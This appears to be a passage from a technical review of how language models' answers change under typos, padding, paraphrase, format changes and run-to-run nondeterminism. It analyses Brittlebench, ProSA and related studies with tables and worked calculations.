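Whether an answer flips depends only on the ratio of the margin to the shift. Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving the shift, so we can't tell from flip rates alone which of them has changed in a larger model. Doubling both has no effect. Training can make all of a model's probabilities more extreme without changing how it ranks the answers, so a more confident model is not necessarily more robust.

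This model is only an illustration, because real shifts vary from question to question and often push many answers the same way. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) finds that, in models that read both text and images, irrelevant text changes the margin roughly linearly, so the new margin is about *a* times the old one plus *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, every "yes" with a margin below 0.5 becomes a "no", and every "no" stays a "no".

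One part of the model needs no assumptions about randomness. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this part for image classifiers, which choose the label with the highest score. Changing the image can flip the label only if the margin is no larger than the change in the chosen label's score plus the largest change in any other label's score. The proof is simple arithmetic and also applies to a choice between answer letters.

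### Flips where the margin is small

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added typos, then tested three sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly before the edits into four groups by the gap in probability between its top two answers. As expected, the group with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong in all six models.

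Their results also suggest how size helps. The table compares the original questions with the most heavily edited ones. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it rises as *p* falls.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.8 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.3 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.7 | 0.023 |
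| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 | 0.024 |

Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities were not consistently steadier. In Gemma, the accuracy loss halved from the smallest model to the largest, while the rise in log loss more than tripled. This is consistent with larger models having wider margins but similar or larger shifts. The evidence is weak because both columns are net changes, in which gains and losses cancel, and the difference in accuracy loss between Qwen 3 8B and 32B is about 37 questions out of 3,360.

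Gemma's log loss is also hard to compare across sizes because these models are overconfident. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each model's scores by a constant, which shrinks margins and shifts by the same factor. For Gemma 3 27B on the heavily edited questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.6 points to 3.1 without changing any answers.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, found a stronger link between confidence and stability. They tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One of these, Jev, classified rows of data laid out in different ways, for example as a list, as JSON or with the columns shuffled. At least one of six layout changes altered its decision on 34% of the rows. Among the quarter of rows where Jev was most confident, only 0.9%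 had a decision that changed.

How well a model's confidence predicts whether its decision will change depends on how testers measure that confidence. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed its decision on 32% of the rows. When Zhang and colleagues measured its confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed, it changed its decision on only 2.6% of the rows in its most confident quarter. When they asked it to state its confidence, the figure for the most confident quarter was 23%.

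Some answers with small margins would flip even if the prompt stayed the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of responses twice under the same instructions. Its verdict changed on 43% of the prompts where it had been evenly balanced and on about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. Attributing every flip to a new prompt therefore overstates prompt sensitivity, most of all for the least confident answers.

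### Size and confidence in ProSA

*ProSA*, the 2024 paper that introduced the PromptSensiScore, is an early source for the claim that confidence explains robustness. Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open chat models with 12 prompts per question on four benchmarks. Their results on model size were mixed, although they report in the abstract that larger models were more robust. Llama 3 70B was the most robust, followed by two much smaller models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Three Qwen 1.5 models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, were about equally sensitive.

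A model's average accuracy limits this score, much as it limits the standard deviation. If a model answers a question correctly under a share *p* of 12 prompts, the question scores 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 12/11. For a given average accuracy, the average score is highest when *p* is the same for every question. The table applies this limit to the paper's results on HumanEval.

| Model | Average accuracy | PromptSensiScore | Maximum at that accuracy | Share of maximum |
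|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

After this correction, the two most accurate models are the least robust, and Llama 3 70B is only slightly steadier than the 8B version. Zhuo and colleagues examined individual problems to see why GPT-4o was less robust than Llama 3 70B. On hard problems, GPT-4o often succeeded with some prompts and failed with others, while Llama tended to fail with all of them. The score counts consistent failure as robustness, so a model can become more sensitive by starting to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

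Size helped more when the prompt included solved examples. Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen 1.5 models from 7B to 110B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without examples, the models were about equally sensitive to changes in the prompt. As the researchers added up to seven examples, the larger models became steadier than the smaller ones. On open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judged answer quality, larger models were slightly less steady. Sensitivity was 0.036 for Qwen 1.5 72B and 0.022 for the 14B, and 0.016 for Llama 3 70B and 0.013 for the 8B.

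Zhuo and colleagues measured confidence in three models on CommonsenseQA by averaging the highest next-token probability over the 12 prompts. Each model's average confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest sensitivity. But the researchers warn that confidence levels can't be compared between models with different vocabularies. The result therefore explains why a model is steadier on some questions than on others, but not why one model is steadier than another.

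A single model's answers also vary less in quality on instructions it handles well. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the commercial model Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and a second model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had lower standard deviations, and a linear fit explained 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but they did not vary model size.

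Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a single failure among 11 good answers both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. Some of the rewrites also made the instruction vaguer, which may have changed what counted as a good answer.

### How far a new prompt moves the output

Liu and Chu studied the shift rather than the margin. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the model's internal representations of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let *g* be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. For a small difference between the prompts,

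ln *P*(*h*₁) − ln *P*(*h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near *h*₀. The right-hand side is largest when the difference points exactly along the gradient, and it then equals the product of their lengths. The change in log-probability is therefore at most about

‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the prompts are 10 units apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about 2.7.

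The distance between the representations of equivalent prompts grows from layer to layer, reaching about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Typos generally moved the representations furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases.

The bound is an upper limit on a model's sensitivity, and the actual sensitivity may be far lower. If the difference between two prompts is at right angles to the gradient, the log-probability hardly changes, however far apart the prompts are. The expansion is also accurate only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge the approximation error, but they found that within a model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore.

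On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability that Qwen 1.5 4B assigned to the right letter changed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts, which corresponds to a factor of 12 in probability. When Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's representation with that of the other prompt three-quarters of the way through the model, the average change fell to 0.73.

In a regression of the raw scores on the template and the question, the template had the larger influence in nine of the 11 models, all except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But raising the scores of all four options equally leaves the margin unchanged, so this result does not mean that the template usually decides the answer.

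None of this explains why larger models might be steadier. The 11 models had at most 4 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu compared sizes only to see which half of the template mattered more. In the Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, changing a word in the second half affected the smallest models more than changing one in the first half. This difference disappeared or reversed in larger models. Two older series, GPT-2 and Pythia, did not follow the pattern.

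### Training with the size held fixed

Training can make a model's answers harder to flip without changing its size. The developers of Clef and Kev-27B, two of the decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested, made them by training Qwen3.8-27B to give accurate probabilities. Renaming or reordering the options changed 2% to 8% of row classifications for Clef, Kev-27B and Jev, but 14% to 30% for Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Part of Clef's advantage comes from its software, which sorts the options before passing them to the model.

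The training did not help with changes to the table itself. At least one of these changes altered 32% of the classifications made by each of Clef, Kev-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. Training can therefore make a model robust to one kind of change without making it less sensitive to another.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy. Their formats are question types, which differ more than the layouts discussed so far. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions and had language models rewrite each as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Each format had three wordings, and a model passed a format if it answered at least two of the three correctly.

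They then trained models on some of the questions and tested them on others. The table shows the share of test questions that each model passed in at least one format and the share it passed in all four. The last column is the second share divided by the first, a ratio the paper calls cross-format robustness.

| Model | Extra training | At least one format | All four formats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
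| GLM4-9B | none | 76.7% | 12.1% | 0.16 |
| GLM4-9B | multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 0.15 |
| GLM4-9B | all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 0.21 |
| GLM4-32B | none | 89.9% | 26.0% | 0.29 |
| GLM4-32B | all four formats | 93.3% | 31.1% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 67.1% | 6.7% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all four formats | 90.1% | 13.4% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 74.0% | 15.3% | 0.21 |

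More multiple-choice training left all-format success unchanged, so the gain came from the variety of formats. Liu and colleagues got three-quarters of that gain by rewriting only the 30% of questions on which GLM4-9B had been least consistent.

Size affected the ratio more than training did in both families. The untrained GLM4-32B had a higher ratio than the fully trained 9B model, and the untrained Llama 70B had a higher ratio than the trained 8B. But even in the best case, GLM4-32B with full training, the model passed 93% of the questions in at least one format and only 31% in all of them.

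Guessing accounts for part of that gap. A model that guessed at random would pass the true-or-false format half the time, and each pass counts as a question it can answer in at least one format. This raises the middle column and lowers the ratio, especially for weak models, which guess more.

Higher accuracy could also explain much of the gain in consistency from training. GLM4-9B scored lowest on fill-in-the-blank questions, with 24.8% correct before training and 32.5% after. Of the questions it passed in that format, the share it passed in all four formats rose from 49% to 60%, a relative increase of 24%. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions rose by the same proportion, so better true-or-false answers alone could account for the extra consistency.

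### Conflicting lessons from different phrasings

In his 2026 master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh compared the effects of model size and training method. He trained 1B and 8B Llama models and 0.6B and 8B Qwen 3 models on 48 datasets, most with several prompt templates per question, and tested them on 11 datasets they had not seen.

His main measure is the variance of a question's score across templates, averaged over the questions that the model answered well under at least one template. Without this restriction, a model that always failed would look robust. With the best training methods, the variance was about 0.06 in the small models and below 0.03 in the large ones. Across all methods, the small models' variance was several times that of the large models, and training method generally mattered less than size.

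One group of methods did make a large difference to the small models. During training, each template produces a gradient that tells the program which way to adjust every parameter. In the 1B Llama, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging their gradients canceled about a fifth of the total adjustment. One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, deals with this in three steps:

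1. Discard the smallest adjustments from each template.
2. For each parameter, find the direction with the larger total adjustment.
3. Average only the adjustments in that direction.

This method and a close variant of it roughly halved the variance of the small models, but had no such advantage in the 8B models. A penalty for giving different outputs under different templates worked even less reliably. It made the Llama models more consistent on the training templates, but the benefit did not carry over to new tasks.

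The comparison of sizes has a serious confound. Sadrieh adjusted all the parameters of the small models, but trained the 8B models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. This may partly explain the difference in variance. The two Llama models also come from different releases.

The Qwen results are the most interesting for separating size from accuracy, because the 8B model's average score was only slightly higher than the 0.6B model's, while its variance was much lower. Yet the gap between its best and worst templates was larger. This can happen if the remaining shifts affect many questions in the same way. The gap between the best and worst templates for a whole dataset was about a third of the average gap for a single question in the 0.6B model, and about 60% in the 8B model. The larger model's answers changed less from template to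 template, but the changes canceled out less, so the dataset-level gap alone would make it look less robust.

### Separating size from accuracy

The link between small margins and flips within a single model is well measured, as is the effect of training a model on several formats, although that training also raised accuracy. It is plausible, but not yet established, that larger models are steadier because they have wider margins. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) gives this explanation and adds that larger models write out more reasoning steps, but it supports both claims by citing earlier work. Size might also reduce the shifts themselves, which would fit the finding that contributions from small sets of words become steadier in larger models. Neither result shows how much of the reduction in flips comes from each cause.

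A better experiment would compare models that differ in size but not in accuracy. A researcher could take a copy of a large model saved partway through training, when it scores the same on a benchmark as a fully trained smaller model, and test both with the same set of prompt templates. Pythia would suit this because its developers published such copies for every model size, but its models are weak, so the questions would have to be easy.

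Two models can have the same average accuracy even if one is nearly certain on half the questions and guesses on the rest. A researcher comparing their consistency should therefore also match individual questions by how often each model gets them right, using one set of templates for the matching and another for the test. Using the same set for both would bias the comparison, because some questions would look stable only by luck.

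For each question, the researcher would record the margin under a reference prompt and how much it changes under each new prompt. Dividing the typical change by the typical margin would remove differences in how extreme the models' probabilities are. If the larger model still flipped less often on matched questions, size would have an effect beyond accuracy; otherwise, larger models would be steadier only because they get more questions right.

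## Frontier models under typos, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that even frontier models lost several points of accuracy when prompts were superficially edited. They therefore reject the common assumption that prompt sensitivity is a weakness only of small models. But many of the larger models did lose less accuracy than smaller ones, mainly when the edits left the words of the question intact.

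The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning before answering. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompts: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA (math word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions).

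### Four kinds of edit

Romanou and colleagues sorted their 15 edits into four groups:

- **Word-level edits** add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- **Padding** puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** has GPT-4o reword the question by changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure or anything it likes.

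The typos were heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one. The program that added them left equations alone.

The paper defines an edit as meaning-preserving if the right answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words) and found only five failures. In one kind of failure, an edit broke up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts read a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5's verdicts 94% of the time. These checks show that a careful reader could still answer the questions, but they don't measure how many mistakes people would make when half the words contain typos.

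### How the brittleness score works

The brittleness score calculation splits the variance in a model's grades into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Here is an invented example with three questions and four prompts.

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
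| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Half of the 12 grades are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Average the last column to get the prompt part, (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.083.
3. Take the variance of the shares 1, 0.5 and 0 to get the question part, which is 0.167. The two parts add up to the total.
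4. Divide the prompt part by the total. The brittleness score is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

In symbols, if *Y* is the grade, *D* the question and *P* the prompt,

Var(*Y*) = Var_*D*(E_*P*[*Y* | *D*]) + E_*D*[Var_*P*(*Y* | *D*)].

The share of variance attributed to the prompt was about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any randomness between runs counts as an effect of the prompt. The score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher edits would raise it for every model.

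Among the open models, the score was similar at all sizes, which the paper presents as evidence against a benefit from scale. But the score is a share of the total variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's average accuracy, so sensitivity to the prompt can fall a lot while the score stays the same. Suppose two models both have a score of 0.5, one with 50% accuracy and the other with 90%. The variance due to the prompt is 0.125 for the first and 0.045 for the second. The chance that two randomly drawn prompts give different grades is twice that variance, so it is 25% for the first model and 9% for the second.

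MMLU and GPQA had the highest scores of the six benchmarks, with over half of the variance coming from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on these tests and now differ mainly in robustness. GPQA's questions are at graduate level, so guessing seems at least as likely an explanation there. A guess changes easily, and a model that guessed afresh under every prompt would have a score close to 1.

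### Losses by model

The table shows how many accuracy points each model lost to the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
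| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models has half the average loss of the smaller, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest average loss. The loss of up to about 21% given in the abstract matches the smallest Llama's result with quotation marks around the text.

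Qwen 3 does not improve steadily with size. The 8B model does worse than the 4B because of a single edit. Quotation marks lower its score by 16.5 points, while spaces and line breaks lower it by less than 2.

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

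GPT-5 is the main exception to the idea that more capable models are more robust, but its losses are odd. Each of the 12 edits other than padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1 from them. GPT-5 also scored lower than Qwen 3 4B on the unedited questions, at 74.0%. It may be this sensitive when it does little reasoning, or something besides the edits may have differed between the runs, such as how much the model reasoned. If such a difference caused a constant loss of about 3.5 points, typos would account for a further loss of about 6 points.

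### Why padding and typos differ

Llama 3.1 70B improved on 8B mostly on edits that add text around the question. Padding accounts for nearly half of the reduction in the average loss, augmentation for about 40%, and word-level edits for only 10%.

Part of this gain is probably better compliance with output instructions. The models had to put their chosen letter between answer tags, and the grading program ignored everything else. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks cut the 8B model's score to 10.7%. Guessing would give 20% to 25%, so the program probably found no valid letter in many responses. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks and also found that much of the difference in accuracy between prompt formats depended on whether a program could read the answer.

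Other evidence suggests that frontier models have become less sensitive to prompt layout, even at similar accuracy. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) varied the format of prompts on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |
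| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |

GPT-4.1 was only 2 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was a sixth as large. Higher accuracy cannot explain that difference. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the smaller spread to scale, though GPT-4.1 also differs from Qwen in its training, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Some tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

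Size helped much less with typos. The cleanest comparison in *Brittlebench* is within Qwen 3, whose three models score within 6 points of one another on unedited questions. Typos lowered their scores by 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points, from the smallest model (4B) to the largest (32B). This small gain did not hold when the prompt included solved examples. Typos then lowered the 32B model's score by 18.3 points, twice the drop for either smaller model.

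Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, the least of the eight models. Its 6.5-point loss in the table comes from runs of extra spaces, which lowered Qwen 3 4B's score by only 2.5 points.

A loss in points can also understate how much more robust the larger Llama was. Guessing would give about 24% on these benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43.5% on the unedited questions. The most damaging word-level edit therefore removed about half of its advantage over guessing, compared with 17% for the 70B model and 12% for Claude Opus 4.5. Error rates give the opposite impression, as they did for GPT-4 on MMLU, because the most damaging word-level edit raised Opus's error rate by 30% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 17%.

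A model can ignore padding because the question is still intact, but it has to reconstruct whatever a typo removes. Experiments by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, support this distinction. They changed one character in 10% of the words in a prompt, either replacing it with one from a neighboring key or swapping it with the next letter. Neighboring-key typos lowered the scores of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 11 to 15 points on average. Filler such as "um" or "you know" lowered scores by less than 2 points on any task.

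Typos probably cause errors because a misspelled word splits into unusual tokens. Among questions the models had answered correctly without typos, a one-standard-deviation increase in this splitting nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. The kind of fragment also matters. Errors like those made by text-scanning software split words even more but did little harm to Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps because the fragments were more familiar.

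Increasing model size cannot prevent some of these errors. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, swaps that affected a number turned 77% of right answers wrong, compared with 33% for other swaps. Swapping two digits changes the problem, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong.

Larger models coped better with the other perturbations. On GSM8K, neighboring-key typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 18 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by about 1. Swapped letters lowered their accuracy by 28 and 13 points, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different releases and the 70B answered only 100 questions. The 8B results are also unstable. In a second experiment with the same model, benchmark and rate of letter swaps, the 8B's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

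Training also affects how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of about the same size. Converting requests to lowercase did not measurably reduce accuracy. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness to typos among small open models. On one reasoning test, Phi-4's accuracy fell 9.8% while Llama 3.2 1B's rose slightly, though a weak model has little accuracy to lose.

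Romanou and colleagues also tested two tasks that require longer answers, but those results are harder to interpret. On HumanEval, word-level edits reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1% because the model copied the corrupted text into its program, writing names such as "numbe r". A HumanEval prompt contains the beginning of the program, so these edits broke code that the model had to continue. The check of whether edits preserved meaning covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks.

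In *Brittlebench*, padding cut Qwen 3 32B's GSM8K score from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 54% to 49%. The scores without padding suggest a grading problem, because Llama 3.3 70B got 95% right when Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tested it on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions. If *Brittlebench*'s grading missed many correct answers even without edits, some of the score changes may reflect the form of the models' answers rather than their mathematics.

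### Does written reasoning help?

A model that works through a problem in writing might notice a typo and correct for it. Romanou and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 answer nearly 84,000 prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The edited prompts had typos, deleted words or extra spaces.

| | Clean accuracy | Edited accuracy | Drop (points) | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
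| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 35% |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, which is statistically significant but small. The increase in the error rate hardly changed, so the benefit may only reflect the model's higher accuracy. The test also left out responses from which the researchers could not extract an answer, so it provides little evidence about formatting failures.

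The edits also affected the reasoning, which GPT-5 rated about 2 points lower in quality on a 100-point scale when the prompt contained errors. Answers were more often right when the reasoning was rated higher, but this does not show that worse reasoning caused the mistakes, because a hard question could produce both.

Reasoning appeared to make typos more harmful to GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Neighboring-key typos lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high, although its accuracy on clean questions was almost the same in both settings. The difference is 22 questions out of 400, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, reasoning halved the loss. This is much weaker evidence than the Claude test, but it gives no reason to expect reasoning to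 help much against typos.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) studied agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) and also found little connection between reasoning ability and robustness to noise. Reasoning models often failed to filter out irrelevant or faulty information and sometimes made up explanations for it.

Reasoning models can still perform very consistently when only the wording of the instructions changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions. The first was a plain request for the answer, the second added an expert persona and a method, and the third allowed only a letter as the reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

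In *Brittlebench*, adding a persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4 points when it did minimal reasoning. The LSAT result suggests that GPT-5 is steadier when it can reason, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation. The experiment also doesn't show that small models are much more sensitive. The two smallest, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored around 57% and 63%, and their averages moved by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Ku could not rule out a true change of more than 2 points for these models, because scores in the middle of the scale are statistically noisier.

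### Changes in model rankings

An edit that hurts some models more than others can change which one scores best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. For instance, with quotation marks around the text, Qwen 3 8B's average score fell from 78.5% to 62.0%, below the 4B model's 68.5%.

Many of the changes in ranking were slight. If two neighbors among six models swap places, the rank correlation with the original order is 0.94. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, little more than one such swap. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models much more, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. On small benchmarks, chance alone could swap two models with similar scores.

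Padding thus had the largest effect on comparisons between models, even though it hardly affected the two commercial ones. Someone choosing between small open models should test them with the exact layout the final program will use. Several flaws at once can do much more harm than one. Pairs of edits lowered Qwen 3 8B's MMLU score by up to 45 points.

### Tests of newer models

There is less evidence on the models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it does not suggest that prompt sensitivity has disappeared. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighboring-key typos and 5.0 to swapped letters, while the much older GPT-4o lost 8.0 and 6.0. The test used only 400 questions, and the results show no clear improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

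*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on multi-turn scientific tasks. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2% under 13 kinds of perturbation. The stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 4.6 points, more than the lighter V4 Flash, which lost 3.7. Some of these perturbations may change more than the surface of a prompt, so the losses are not comparable with those from typos or padding.

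Wording also affects the newest models' output when there is no right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature on another planet and scored how novel the results were. Its six prompts worded the same request differently, using "imagine" or "picture", for example, and "creature" or "organism". Across these prompts, average scores ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. These shifts are not necessarily errors, since a writer might also respond differently to "creature" and "organism".

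## The same prompt asked many times

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a larger model that varies less from run to run will also look more robust to changes in the prompt.

### How temperature affects repetition

Most of the variation comes from random sampling. Before drawing a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 60% and C 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.3, these become 79% and 21%. The chance that at least nine of ten answers agree rises from 5% to 36%, although the model is the same.

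*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, requested a temperature of zero on every call. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the temperature parameter, but the service that relayed the requests accepted them anyway. A tester could therefore ask for a temperature of zero and unknowingly get randomly sampled answers.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

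At a temperature of zero, the answer can change only if the model's probabilities change. They do change slightly, because computers round after each step of a calculation, which makes the result depend on the order of the steps. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240.

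According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the same prompt can give different results because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The server may split up the sums differently for large and small batches, so the result for one user can depend on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time.

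The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so responses can differ in wording without differing in substance.

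When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. Such routines can still give different results on different types of GPU, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses.

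Rounding can also change benchmark scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of a 7B reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups, compared with under 2 points for two ordinary chat models of similar size. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger mathematics test, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1 point. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

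Reasoning models' responses are more likely to differ between runs of the same prompt because they are longer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 100-token response would stay the same 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token response almost never would.

Larger models do not seem to have less rounding noise. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times alongside different mixes of other requests and measured how much the token probabilities changed. They changed by about the same amount in Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

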